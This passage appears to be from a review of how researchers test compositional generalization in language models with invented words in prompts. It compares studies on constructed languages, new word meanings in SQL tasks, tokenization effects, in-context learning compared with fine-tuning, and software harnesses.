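Using a word correctly can also require knowing what kind of word it is. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but avoid "the asleep child", and they treat similar adjectives the same way. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* reports that models including GPT-5.4 follow this pattern with familiar adjectives but do not extend it to invented ones, although the same models could infer an invented noun's meaning from the preceding text. The paper notes that people may recognize an invented adjective as belonging to this class while the models do not.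 If so, the models fail to identify the kind of adjective, rather than failing to combine it correctly with other words.

Existing invented languages, such as Klingon and Esperanto, are a possible source of tests. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, translate sentences between English and 21 of these languages. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many sequences of letters and words it shared with a reference translation. When translating into English, the ten open models averaged 35.2 for languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones and 14.5 for languages whose vocabulary was built from scratch.

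This test is uncontrolled because the languages have websites and fan communities, and the researchers did not withhold any combinations. They searched the pretraining corpus of one model, OLMo 2, and found text in these languages. More exposure was associated with better translation for the languages with borrowed vocabulary.

One of their experiments helps separate the effect of unfamiliar words from that of unfamiliar grammar. When they added dictionary entries for the words in a sentence to the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.8 points on the languages built from scratch and 5.1 points on the others. Missing vocabulary was part of the problem, and the model could make some use of definitions in the prompt.

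### Which failures are failures to combine?

The table compares the main studies by the conditions that a controlled prompt needs.

| Study | What is new in the prompt | Is the tested combination withheld? | Are there queries on shown combinations? | Is there a check on the parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* | Nothing, as the words are English | Yes | Yes | No |
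| An and colleagues | Output words, in one experiment | Yes | No | No |
| McPheat and colleagues | Direction words | No | Not separately | Yes, one-step problems |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Links between features and changes | Yes | Yes | Only through errors |
| Liu and colleagues | Meanings of symbols | Usually not | Yes | Yes, simple queries |
| Lepori and colleagues | Positions of words | Yes | No | Yes, positions given directly |

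No study meets every condition, but together they suggest that some failures come from not learning the parts and others from not combining them. GPT-4o's errors on one-step problems with invented directions were failures to learn the parts. The Gemini models' errors on the grid largely were too, since they almost disappeared when the prompt stated the positions. Models in the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Mondorf and colleagues often carried out one operation correctly and ignored the others, which is a failure to combine.

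The most informative comparisons changed how the prompt presented the parts and kept the combination the same. McPheat and colleagues could make such a comparison by adding a word list to their prompt. If GPT-4o then answered nearly every one-step problem correctly but still guessed on two-step problems, that would support their conclusion about composition much more strongly. They would also need to compare this result with the model's results in English, where its accuracy already falls from 99% to 60%.

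Another option is to design queries so that different strategies lead to different wrong answers. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) does this with made-up words whose endings depend on two attributes, each with two values. The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the fourth on a new word. Suppose the attributes were size and colour, and the prompt showed the endings for small red, small blue and large red things. A model that copied the most similar example would give a large blue thing an ending it had already seen, while a model that combined the attributes would produce a new one. In ordinary tests, both strategies often lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

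### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could help with both kinds of failure, because a model can first list what each new word means and then apply the meanings one at a time.

Reasoning helped in the tests with directions. With English words, o4-mini got 65% of the five-step problems right, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. With invented words, it led by 14 points on one-step problems and 20 points on five-step problems. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

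In Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, o3-mini did far better than the other general-purpose models on shown changes but worst of all on withheld ones. The researchers ran it at its low reasoning setting, which evidently was not enough for the withheld changes. The result does not show what longer reasoning would achieve.

Liu and colleagues varied the written steps but kept the same models. Ordinary worked examples, which showed the intermediate result of the combined task, raised average accuracy across the twelve models only from 63.6% to 66.7%, and five models got worse. Some models wrote two steps but performed the wrong operation in one of them. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" but then reversed the words' meanings again instead of swapping the words.

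The researchers then labeled the steps and rewrote each simple example to show which step it belonged to, with question marks for the missing steps. Average accuracy rose to 73.4%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, did not require the labels: its accuracy rose from 77.2% to 92.2% with ordinary worked examples and was 91.3% with the labeled ones. Writing out the steps may therefore be enough for a stronger model, while a weaker one may also need labels showing which examples apply to which step.

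When Lepori and colleagues cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens, the model generally did worse. But Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning at all, especially when it only had to continue a sequence of words arranged in a line. The researchers speculate that without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on its internal representation of the line, which may have been more accurate than what it wrote.

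## What is new about a concept introduced in a prompt

The third premise of the argument for prompts is that a prompt can introduce concepts the model has never met. But a corpus can lack the string "bahufowu" and still contain everything an experimenter might use it to mean. At least five things can be new to the model:

1. The word form: the string itself does not occur in the pretraining data. "Dax" fails this test, since the DAX is Germany's main stock index.
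2. The pairing of a form with a familiar meaning: the model knows what jumping is, but has never seen "dax" used for it.
3. The meaning: no word or stock phrase in the data expresses it.
4. The rule of combination: the data contain nothing that works like the new word "kiki", which reverses what stands on either side of it.
5. The task format: the data contain no problems that translate some invented phrases and ask for another.

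A concept introduced in a prompt can be new in one respect and familiar in others. In a test from *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt gives an alphabet in a changed order and asks for the next letter. The letters and the word "next" are familiar, but the order is new. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, did worse the more the order differed from the usual one.

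The table compares three concepts that a prompt might introduce.

| Concept | What is new | What the model already knows | What success on a withheld combination would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dax" means "jump" | The pairing, and perhaps the form | Jumping, and rules such as "twice" | It can put one word in place of another |
| A "binne" is any furry four-legged animal | The form, the pairing and a category with no everyday name | Fur, legs, animals and how English nouns combine | It can use a description as the meaning of a word |
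| "Florp" rearranges the cells of a 3 × 3 grid in an arbitrary way | The form, the pairing and the meaning | Cells, positions and doing one thing after another | It can combine operations that it learned from the prompt |

There are 9! = 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine cells of a 3×3 grid. Only eight of these are rotations or reflections, including the one that leaves the grid unchanged, so an operation drawn at random is unlikely to have a name. If the experimenter draws two operations, the prompt has to show which comes first, because only about one pair in 12,000 gives the same result in either order. The puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues designed are closer to "dax means jump", because they attach new cues to familiar changes such as flipping.

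Even "florp" is not new all the way down, since a model needs the idea of a position to learn it.

### When a new word is only a new name

Most invented words in published tests rename something familiar, and models already know rules like "twice", so these tests arguably introduce no new concepts. They don't need to, because compositional generalization is by definition about familiar parts, and only the tested combination has to be unseen. An and colleagues likewise withhold only the combination.

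This reply works if the model cannot get the answer by translating the query into something in its pretraining data. But if the prompt says "dax means jump", the model can turn the new phrase "dax twice" into "jump twice" and recall JUMP JUMP from a copy of SCAN on the web.

Substitution is worth testing as a separate ability. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) calls it substitutivity and tests it by adding a synonym for a known function to a network's training data. In the harder version, the synonym appears only in inputs that contain no other function. The score measures how consistent the outputs are when one synonym replaces the other, so a network that makes the same mistake with both words still passes.

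A model can also substitute symbols within the prompt. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, analyze tasks in which strings such as AA have the label +1 and strings such as AB have the label −1. A learner that has never seen the letter C should label CC as +1, because only the pattern matters. They distinguish this from broader compositional splits because only the symbol names change between training and test, while the rule stays the same.

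Their distinction suggests checking whether a consistent renaming can turn one of a prompt's examples into the query. For example, replacing "dax" with "lug" and RED with BLUE turns "dax fep → RED RED RED" into "lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE". The simplest withheld combination is therefore a renamed example. A query such as "lug fep kiki wif" is not, if the prompt never shows "fep" and "kiki" together. Both queries satisfy the set definition, but only the second requires the model to combine rules it has seen separately.

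Renaming can be difficult in itself, since models did poorly with invented direction words in the study by McPheat and colleagues. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with the new names, and even a high score shows little about composition.

### Binnes and bams

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, includes a task that defines two invented words and asks about a phrase that contains both. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler et al., 2022) gives an example in which "binne" means any four-legged animal with fur and "bam" means a basic house. The model has to choose whether a binne bam is a place for people, animals, birds or researchers.

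GPT-3 got 29% of the questions right without solved examples and 14% to 21% with one to three. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The researchers then had the model list things that fit each definition, such as "cat" and "rabbit" for "binne" and "hut" and "cottage" for "bam". They replaced the invented words in the sentence with every pair of listed words, as in "A cat cottage is a place for animals", and averaged the probabilities the model gave each answer. They also adjusted for how probable the answer was with the invented words left in.

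Accuracy rose to 64%, and to 71% with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 could evidently interpret the definitions one at a time and had enough knowledge of animals and dwellings to answer, but it had trouble using the new words together. Some of the improvement may have come from the averaging and the adjustment rather than from replacing the words. All these scores are close to multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 questions, so a single answer would change the score by about 7 points.

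A model also doesn't need a fixed rule of combination to answer correctly. A dog house is a house for a dog, but a brick house is a house made of bricks, so the model has to judge which relation is plausible. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) criticizes BIG-bench's tasks on combining concepts for using only multiple-choice questions. A model might rule out the option "researchers" without being able to explain what a binne bam is.

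### New meanings in database queries

*MAGNIFICO* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) tested new meanings in a more practical setting, where models had to translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A prompt might define "overpaid" as having a salary above 30,000 and include a request for all overpaid employees hired before a certain date.

The researchers defined 24 meanings. For 18 of them, they compared three names for the meaning: a plausible word such as "overpaid", a string of random letters, and an existing word with a contrary meaning. To separate a model's understanding of the name from its ability to write SQL, they divided its accuracy on questions using the name by its accuracy on the same questions in plain terms, such as "salary more than 30,000", and capped the result at 100%.

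Most models could learn a meaning from a one-line definition, and they generally did best with plausible words. On a subset of eight meanings, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 91% of its accuracy with plausible words and 86% with random strings. StarCoder, a model trained on code, kept about 80% with either.

Success with one new word is mostly evidence that a model can substitute a definition for a word, because replacing "overpaid" with its definition leaves an ordinary SQL problem. The researchers also adapted their questions from Spider, a public benchmark from 2018, so the models may have seen the originals. But some of the meanings are more demanding than "dax means jump", because their translation depends on the rest of the question, whereas "jump" always becomes JUMP in SCAN. For example, "prevalent" means "most frequent" in the SQL test, and "the prevalent age of students" needs a different query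 from "students that do not have the prevalent last name".

All the models struggled when one question contained two new words. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, StarCoder came second, and the others hardly succeeded at all. Patel and colleagues conclude that models have severe difficulty learning several meanings at once. Some of the loss would occur even without any difficulty in combining. Suppose a model understands each word 86% of the time, independently of the other. It will understand both only 74% of the time:

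0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74

Only accuracy below this product is evidence of a problem with the combination. The near-total failure of the weaker models is hard to explain this way, although there were only 94 such questions for each kind of word.

### Random symbols in a grid world

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM find the green circle?*, tested whether code-davinci-002's success depended on its pretraining data by replacing the original words with random symbols that rarely occur in that data. The task comes from ReaSCAN, a dataset in which a model must find the object in a grid that fits a description. The table gives percent accuracy with words, then with symbols. The difficulty levels differ in the number of relative clauses, such as "that is in the same row as a blue square".

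| What the prompt's examples contain | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 78.0 / 68.8 | 33.6 / 28.6 | 22.0 / 20.4 |
| Written reasoning | 95.8 / 97.6 | 43.8 / 37.4 | 19.0 / 21.0 |
| Python code | 100 / 94.4 | 98.4 / 88.4 | 97.8 / 81.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can compose random symbols, and that its success does not come solely from having seen the combinations in pretraining. The scores offer some support for this, but the prompt describes the grid as a list of attributes and values. If the same symbol stands for "green" in both the grid and the description, the model can find the green object by matching strings, without learning that the symbol names a colour.

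ReaSCAN also has test sets that withhold particular pairs of attributes, such as "green" with "circle", but the comparison with symbols did not use them. When the model wrote code, using symbols lowered its score by 5.6 points on the easiest questions and 16.6 points on the hardest. Unfamiliar names seem to lower scores more when there are more parts to combine.

### A verb that resembles no other

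An experimenter can make substitution harder by giving a word a use that no existing word has. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models the verb "blorked" in active sentences and tested them on it in passive ones. An English speaker can infer "That was blorked by it" from "It blorked that" without knowing what blorking is. Wilson and Frank call this form-based productivity, which means extending a word to a new construction because of its grammar and not its meaning.

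The experiments varied how easily "blorked" could be read as a familiar verb. In the first, white things blorked red things, which fits no known English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". In the third, people blorked drinks.

Human participants, who had to put a noun in the right place in each sentence, did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones in the first two experiments. The data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by a factor of 16 in the first and 5 in the second. Every language model did worse on the passive sentences in both. In the third experiment, which had no human participants, GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo 2 still did worse on passives, but BERT did about equally well on both and the Llama model did better on passives.

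Wilson and Frank infer that models succeed by analogy with verbs such as "drink", whereas people can use the link between active and passive sentences directly. If so, a correct passive in the third experiment is partly substitution. The first experiment is the better test of the rule, even though the word form is the same and all the models had seen many passive sentences in pretraining.

The researchers fine-tuned these models instead of prompting them, and the largest had only 2.8 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence of how a large model would handle "blorked" in a prompt. For BERT, they also added the verb as a new token with a random embedding, a method that had made withheld uses hard for T5. But BERT succeeded with such an embedding in the third experiment, so the embedding cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison with people is also selective, because the researchers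 excluded 16 of 56 participants in the first experiment and 22 of 62 in the second, mostly for not learning the active pattern well enough.

### Familiar pieces inside invented words

Another objection is that the tokens in an invented word are familiar to the model and may carry associations. "Blicket", for example, might share a token with "cricket" or "ticket".

In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models share people's associations with invented Italian words. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning. In the other, 60 different speakers saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. For comparison, they used fastText, an older program that represents a word by the overlapping sequences of letters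 in it.

FastText agreed with people's choices 66.3% of the time in the first experiment and 58.1% in the second, where chance is 50%. When choosing between two invented words, the language models agreed with people 48.5% to 58.8% of the time. Only Minerva, a model trained with Italian as a primary language, was reliably above chance, and only with one of two prompts. When choosing between two real words, the other four models were slightly but reliably above chance with at least one prompt.

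These results are somewhat reassuring for experimenters, because spellings that suggest a meaning to people had little effect on the models. But the models may have associations that people lack. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian suffix for small things, and "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". They also describe work by David Haslett in which models overestimated the similarity of items that share a token. The models also missed real similarities, judging "entrons" to be unlike "portons" because the tokenizer had merged the French verb ending "-ons" into the token "rons".

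For some models, the associations may be weak. O4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs for only 16% to 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. GPT-4o was more consistent in some conditions, reaching 60%. Each experiment had only 50 items, and the models had no other information on which to base their guesses. A prompt that states "lug → BLUE" provides much stronger evidence about the word.

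The choice of invented words can change a result. *COMPS* (2022) tests whether models extend the properties of known things to invented ones. When it swapped one set of invented words for another, models made the same choice about 80% of the time on average, and they were less consistent when a test item contained several invented words.

How a model puts tokens together gives one possible reason. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the six models it studied combine the pieces of a word in a way that resembles simple addition. As an idealization, suppose that each token is a list of numbers of length 1, that different tokens are unrelated, and that a word is the sum of its tokens. Two invented words that share one of their two tokens then have a cosine similarity of

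1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction. A model would find these words harder to tell apart than two words with no token in common. An experimenter can avoid this by running the candidate words through the model's tokenizer and choosing words with equal numbers of tokens and no overlap.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) uses the term "tokenization penalty" for a change in performance caused by how a tokenizer splits text. If the penalty is the same for shown and withheld combinations, it cancels out of the absolute generalization gap. Rotating words between roles helps equalize the penalty. Neither taking the difference nor rotating words helps if awkward tokens specifically make recombination harder.

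Random strings in the answers cause a separate problem, because a model can make more errors when the correct answer is improbable text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on reversing lists of words. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. Using invented words only in the query and ordinary colour names in the answer reduces this effect, but an answer such as BLUE BLUE BLUE is still unusual text.

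### Practice with the format

SCAN, BIG-bench, and Lake and Baroni's task are all public, so newer models may have trained on them. A model that read about "fep" during training might repeat a colour three times without using the examples in the prompt.

Changing the words does not fully solve this. If the experimenter replaces "fep" with "gorp", the model can still predict that one of the words triples a colour, because one of them did in the published task. The experimenter can remove this shortcut by also changing the rules. For instance, "gorp" could repeat a colour once for every word in the query, so that the answer to "lug gorp" is BLUE BLUE and the answer to "lug gorp dax" begins with three BLUEs.

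Some tests generate the rules automatically. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) draws its problems at random to limit the influence of the training corpus. *RELIC* puts an invented grammar in the prompt and has the model judge whether a string follows it. New grammars are easy to produce, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. The models tested scored close to chance on the more complex grammars.

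A prompt with newly generated rules still has a familiar format. Computer science textbooks contain many exercises about grammars and strings, and many texts define a term and then use it, as when a contract introduces "the Tenant". Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, make such links between expressions and meanings central to their theory of how pretraining makes in-context learning possible. If they are right, the ability to learn "dax" from a prompt depends on practice with such links during pretraining, and removing that practice would remove the ability too.

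Practice with the format can make a large difference, as it did for Lake and Baroni's small network. Subtracting withheld accuracy from shown accuracy does not cancel this effect, because the practice tasks required the network to recombine words and so improved the ability being tested. Nobody outside the developer knows how many such tasks a commercial model's training included. An experimenter can at least present the same rules in several formats, such as a word list, a table and a short story, and check whether the gap stays the same.

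## Generalizing from a prompt and generalizing from training

The argument for prompts assumes that the examples in a prompt count as training data. They play the same role in a test, but a model learns from them without any change to its weights. The most serious objection to the argument is therefore that an experimenter who uses prompts may control the test well but measure the wrong ability.

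### Two ways of learning in one network

Russin and colleagues describe in-weights learning as an outer process and in-context learning as an inner one. The inner process can develop without anyone programming it, because training favours weights that use earlier text to make better predictions.

Learning from a prompt and learning through training can proceed at different speeds and tend toward different generalizations. After practice on similar tasks, Lake and Baroni's small network learned their invented language from examples in its input, while ordinary training on the same examples failed. Russin and colleagues infer that a network may learn compositionally from its input even if it does not tend to do so through ordinary training.

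They think pretraining can have a similar effect. For instance, a computer program may define a function and then call it several times, and a model predicts the later lines better if it learns the definition. A large corpus contains many passages like this, which give the model practice at learning from earlier text.

On this account, a model could recombine concepts from a prompt but fail to recombine facts stored in its weights, or the reverse. Researchers have found examples of both.

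### Facts that combine only in the prompt

Suppose a model learns that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It should then be able to answer the question "Where was Russ's spouse born?" The primitives here are single facts, and the combination is a question that links two of them.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of invented facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the question that links the two facts and its answer, but this question was withheld for the other 243. The models could recall the separate facts, and they did well on the withheld questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance.

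The researchers then gave Llama 3 8B facts of the same kind in a prompt, mixed with ten unrelated pairs, without fine-tuning it. This time it answered some of the linking questions without writing out a step. An experimenter who used only the prompt would therefore miss the model's inability to combine facts it had learned separately through fine-tuning.

The failure is not complete. In another experiment, Llama 3 8B learned invented facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and the question concerned something it already knew from pretraining, such as who created that language. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If combining them caused no difficulty, and the two kinds of knowledge were independent, it should have answered about 64% of the questions:

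0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

It answered roughly 20%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports even worse results on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For a held-out group of people, models that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday almost never answered the combined question correctly.

One explanation is that fine-tuning stores a fact in a form that the model can state but not use. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied models fine-tuned to replace a fact they had already learned, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. When asked for the head of state of that person's country, a model often names the old country's head of state. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Shi found that the second step of the question, going from the country to its head of state, relies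 on how the middle layers represent the country. After fine-tuning, those layers usually still represent the old country, even though the model answers "Japan" when asked directly.

Shi then replaced this representation with the one the model forms when it reads the new country's name. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one form of the test from between 21% and 28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. Before any fine-tuning, the model had correctly answered 51% of the corresponding questions about its original facts. The fine-tuned model could therefore still take the second step. A new training objective that produces the right representation raised accuracy on the full set of 213 questions to 71%, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning.

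This result also weakens the older method of testing. When a fine-tuned model fails on a withheld combination, the cause may be how it learned the parts during fine-tuning. A prompt avoids this problem by leaving out fine-tuning, but some experimenters may want to study that process.

### Rules that a prompt does not teach

Mondorf and colleagues' grid puzzles are an example of the reverse. Two models that almost never combined three changes from the prompt alone solved most of the puzzles after further training on the examples in the test prompts. That training may also have taught them how such puzzles work in general, so the gain may not come entirely from learning each puzzle's rules.

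Whether a model generalizes better from a prompt or from fine-tuning can depend on its size. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built an artificial body of knowledge about 110 categories, with invented words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. A model might read that "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", and then have to infer that gruds are rony. Gemini 1.5 Flash drew such inferences better when the documents containing the facts were in its prompt than when it had been fine-tuned on them, but the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did better with fine-tuning.

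*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that Transformers tend to apply rules to information in their weights, but to rely on similarity to individual examples when the information is in the input. Large models pretrained on language relied more on rules when using information in the input. The paper suggests that natural language may provide enough practice with rules to reverse the tendency to rely on similarity.

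### Measuring both in the same model

A fair comparison has to give the same model the same information through a prompt and through training. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. When they matched the models and the number of examples, fine-tuned models could also generalize well to data unlike their training data.

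Lampinen and colleagues matched the data too, and one of their experiments has a true compositional split. They invented an operation on mathematical expressions, the "derivatoid", which resembles a derivative but follows different rules. An exponential such as 35^x becomes x^35, and sin(x) becomes meep(x). The derivatoid of a product u × v is

v × u + du × dv

where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v. So 35^x × sin(x) becomes

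sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x)

The examples might include exponentials multiplied by polynomials and logarithms multiplied by trigonometric functions, while the test asks for exponentials multiplied by logarithms.

With few examples, Gemini did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning improved steadily as the number of examples grew, whereas performance with a prompt changed little. Throughout the experiments, scores on withheld combinations were very similar to scores on new examples of familiar combinations, so the generalization gap was close to zero for both ways of learning. The prompt therefore helped Gemini learn the operation from little data, but did not make it better at recombining the parts.

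This evidence is preliminary. The scoring gave partial credit for overlap with the right answer, and the first half of every answer is the original product with its factors swapped. A model could earn credit for this half without applying any of the new rules for exponentials or logarithms, so the partial credit may have hidden a gap.

The differences were larger for other kinds of generalization. After fine-tuning on sentences that give a fictional celebrity's name before a description, Gemini almost never picked the right name when the description came first. With the same data in its prompt, it was nearly always right. Replacing the names with nonsense words significantly reduced its accuracy with the prompt. People who argue for testing with prompts recommend invented words, but these words can lower a model's score on such tests.

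Lampinen and colleagues also put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model draw inferences from it, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then generally gave better results, sometimes better than those from putting the data in the prompt. A model can therefore learn in its weights what it infers from a prompt.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial formal languages and found that fine-tuning was usually better at handling new strings from the same language. Models also differed more from one another when they learned from prompts than when they were fine-tuned, which suggests that two models can perform similarly after fine-tuning but very differently in a prompt test. The test used familiar types of string, so it does not establish which method is better for new combinations.

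### Training a network to learn from its input

Learning from a prompt and learning from training are separate, but training produces the ability to learn from a prompt. In *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Han and Padó (2024) tested whether practice at learning from the input helps a network generalize compositionally. They trained Transformers from scratch on SCAN, COGS and GeoQuery, so pretraining could not affect the result.

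In ordinary training, each command and its translation form a separate example. Han and Padó instead joined many examples into one long sequence, in a new random order each time, and trained the network to predict each translation from everything before it. For SCAN, they also shuffled the output labels, so "jump" might mean J and "run twice" R R in one sequence, while "jump" means R and "run twice" J J in another. The network could not memorize a fixed meaning for "jump", so it had to infer it from the earlier examples in the sequence.

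At test time, the network received a random selection of training examples followed by a query from the compositional test set. Networks trained on in-context learning problems did better on new combinations than networks trained normally. They improved further when training included more of these problems, and the method depended on preventing memorization. This is good evidence that practice at in-context learning can encourage composition. It does not isolate the effect of in-context learning, though, because the networks had trained on the same dataset and could still use what they had stored in their weights, especially on COGS and GeoQuery, where the labels were not shuffled.

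*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary English. Its method, Minnow, takes several sentences that contain the same word, such as "ski", and replaces the word with a placeholder. The model has to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Minnow uses the same placeholder for thousands of words, so the model must work out its meaning from the sentences each time.

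The training sets contained only 5.8 million and 7.8 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child hears in a year. In the test, the model had to match a sentence to one of four new words, each illustrated by four other sentences, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right 72% of the time after training on speech to children and 77% after training on a broader collection. Llama 3 8B, which had far more pretraining, scored 71% and 78% on the same tests.

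A small model can therefore acquire some ability to learn words from a prompt through direct training on that task. But Minnow's test requires little composition, so it is better evidence about learning individual words than about combining them. For example, if one word's sentences are about snow and mountains, a model can match another sentence about snow to that word without knowing how to use it in a new construction.

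### From copying to combining

*From Copying to Composition* used its test with made-up word endings to track how in-context learning develops during pretraining. In this test, a model that copies the most similar example gives a different answer from one that combines the endings for the two attributes.

Of the 17 models tested, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings.

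The researchers also tested copies of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining. They blocked the model's access to different parts of the prompt to find out which part influenced its answer most. At first, the ending in the most similar example had the most influence. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of pretraining, the attribute named in the question became more influential. The model began to choose the right answer more often than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could reliably write the answer without a list of options only at about 3.6 trillion. Long before that, it could copy the word, recall each ending and produce the combinations shown in the prompt.

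Learning the parts was therefore not enough, and more pretraining did not always help. Only four of 16 series of checkpoints ended clearly above chance. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, likewise found that in-context generalization on tests of syntax depended more on the content of the pretraining data and the type of supervision than on model size. Models pretrained on code generalized better.

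The 2026 study then continued training a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on different kinds of text. The model still copied after training on another billion tokens of text with passages that define a term and later use it. Training on artificial documents that define endings and then prompt for them stopped the copying, and the model learned to produce the missing combination. Exercises based on real documents helped the model follow new meanings for labels but did not improve its performance on the endings.

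These experiments make it hard to treat in-context composition as a single ability that a model either has or lacks. Practice with one prompt improved the model's use of that prompt but transferred little to another. A high score on invented word endings may be a poor guide to how the model would handle invented colour words.

### Which ability should a test measure?

One view is that performance in the prompt is what matters, because people use language models through prompts. A user may introduce the names of a company's products and ask about a new combination of them, and the model has to answer without further training. A prompt test closely resembles this situation. On this view, testers can also reasonably choose the prompt that works best. Russin and colleagues report that an OpenAI model got 16.7% right on a compositional split of SCAN with a standard prompt and 99.7% with prompts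 that led it through the problem in steps.

But a prompt test covers only part of how people use models, because people also rely on what a model has stored in its weights. Someone who asks about Russ's spouse may not supply the two facts, and the experiments by Balesni and colleagues show that a model can succeed with both facts in the prompt and fail without them.

Others can reply that the original question was about what a network learns from training. The early experiments that bore on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge tested networks that learned only by changing their weights. Prompting a pretrained model does not answer this question, because the model's abilities already reflect an enormous amount of training. Networks trained from scratch are better suited to it. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) studied such networks and found that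 a standard network can learn to generalize over tasks with a shared compositional structure just from increasing the data and model size.

On another view, a prompt test measures a skill learned in pretraining. "Lug fep" may be a new combination relative to the prompt, while problems of this kind are familiar from pretraining. The training experiments support this view, because they produced or improved in-context learning through practice. So do the differences between models with similar designs but different pretraining.

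A prompt score is still meaningful when the model relies on skills it learned in training. A person solving a new equation also uses a skill learned at school, and we can still test whether they can solve unseen equations. Russin and colleagues suggest that human compositionality may itself depend on earlier experience or evolution, and may work only in the kinds of situations these have prepared us for. However, the score describes the trained model, and cannot show that next-word prediction or the Transformer design generally tends to produce compositional learners.

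The first two views differ mainly on which question to ask, while the third is about where an ability came from. Someone can accept the third and still prefer prompts for practical purposes. But the evidence rules out substituting a prompt test for a training split without saying that the question has changed.

### When software does some of the combining

A test may also cover a model together with its harness, the software that decides what to put in each prompt, runs tools and passes results from one call to the next. *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, 2026) argues that the most advanced Transformers are still poor at compositional generalization, but that a good harness can make up for this by breaking an unfamiliar problem into calls that each resemble something in the model's training data. Tasks with the same structure then give the model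 similar prompts, even if their subject or length differs.

To answer the query "lug fep kiki wif" from the invented colour language, a harness could prompt the model for "lug fep" and "wif" separately, then join the answers in reverse order, as "kiki" requires. The model would never have to process the whole combination. If a programmer wrote the rule for "kiki" into the harness, a correct answer would show that the program can apply the rule. If the model worked out the rule from the examples and wrote the harness's instructions itself, more of the credit would belong to the model. Even then, "lug fep" could be a new combination that the model has to handle in a single call.

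The same issue arose in the tests with directions on a grid, where GPT-4o scored far higher when a separate program worked out the answer from the model's translations. The higher score fairly measures the combined system, but the program did the linking that the model could not do reliably.

A strategy that transfers to similar tasks might also transfer to tasks where it is wrong. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) found in a small experiment that a model trained within a language model harness did not apply the wrong strategy more often than the original model did.

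An experimenter can measure what a harness contributes by running the same model with and without it. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架*, describes such an experiment with a harness that lets models crop, enlarge and measure parts of an image. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna answered 57.1% of questions correctly on the first attempt without the harness and 63.5% with it. The share it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 75.4% to 82.4%. The harness also raised this eight-attempt score for the Qwen models, but not their first-attempt score, so they could solve more problems but not consistently.

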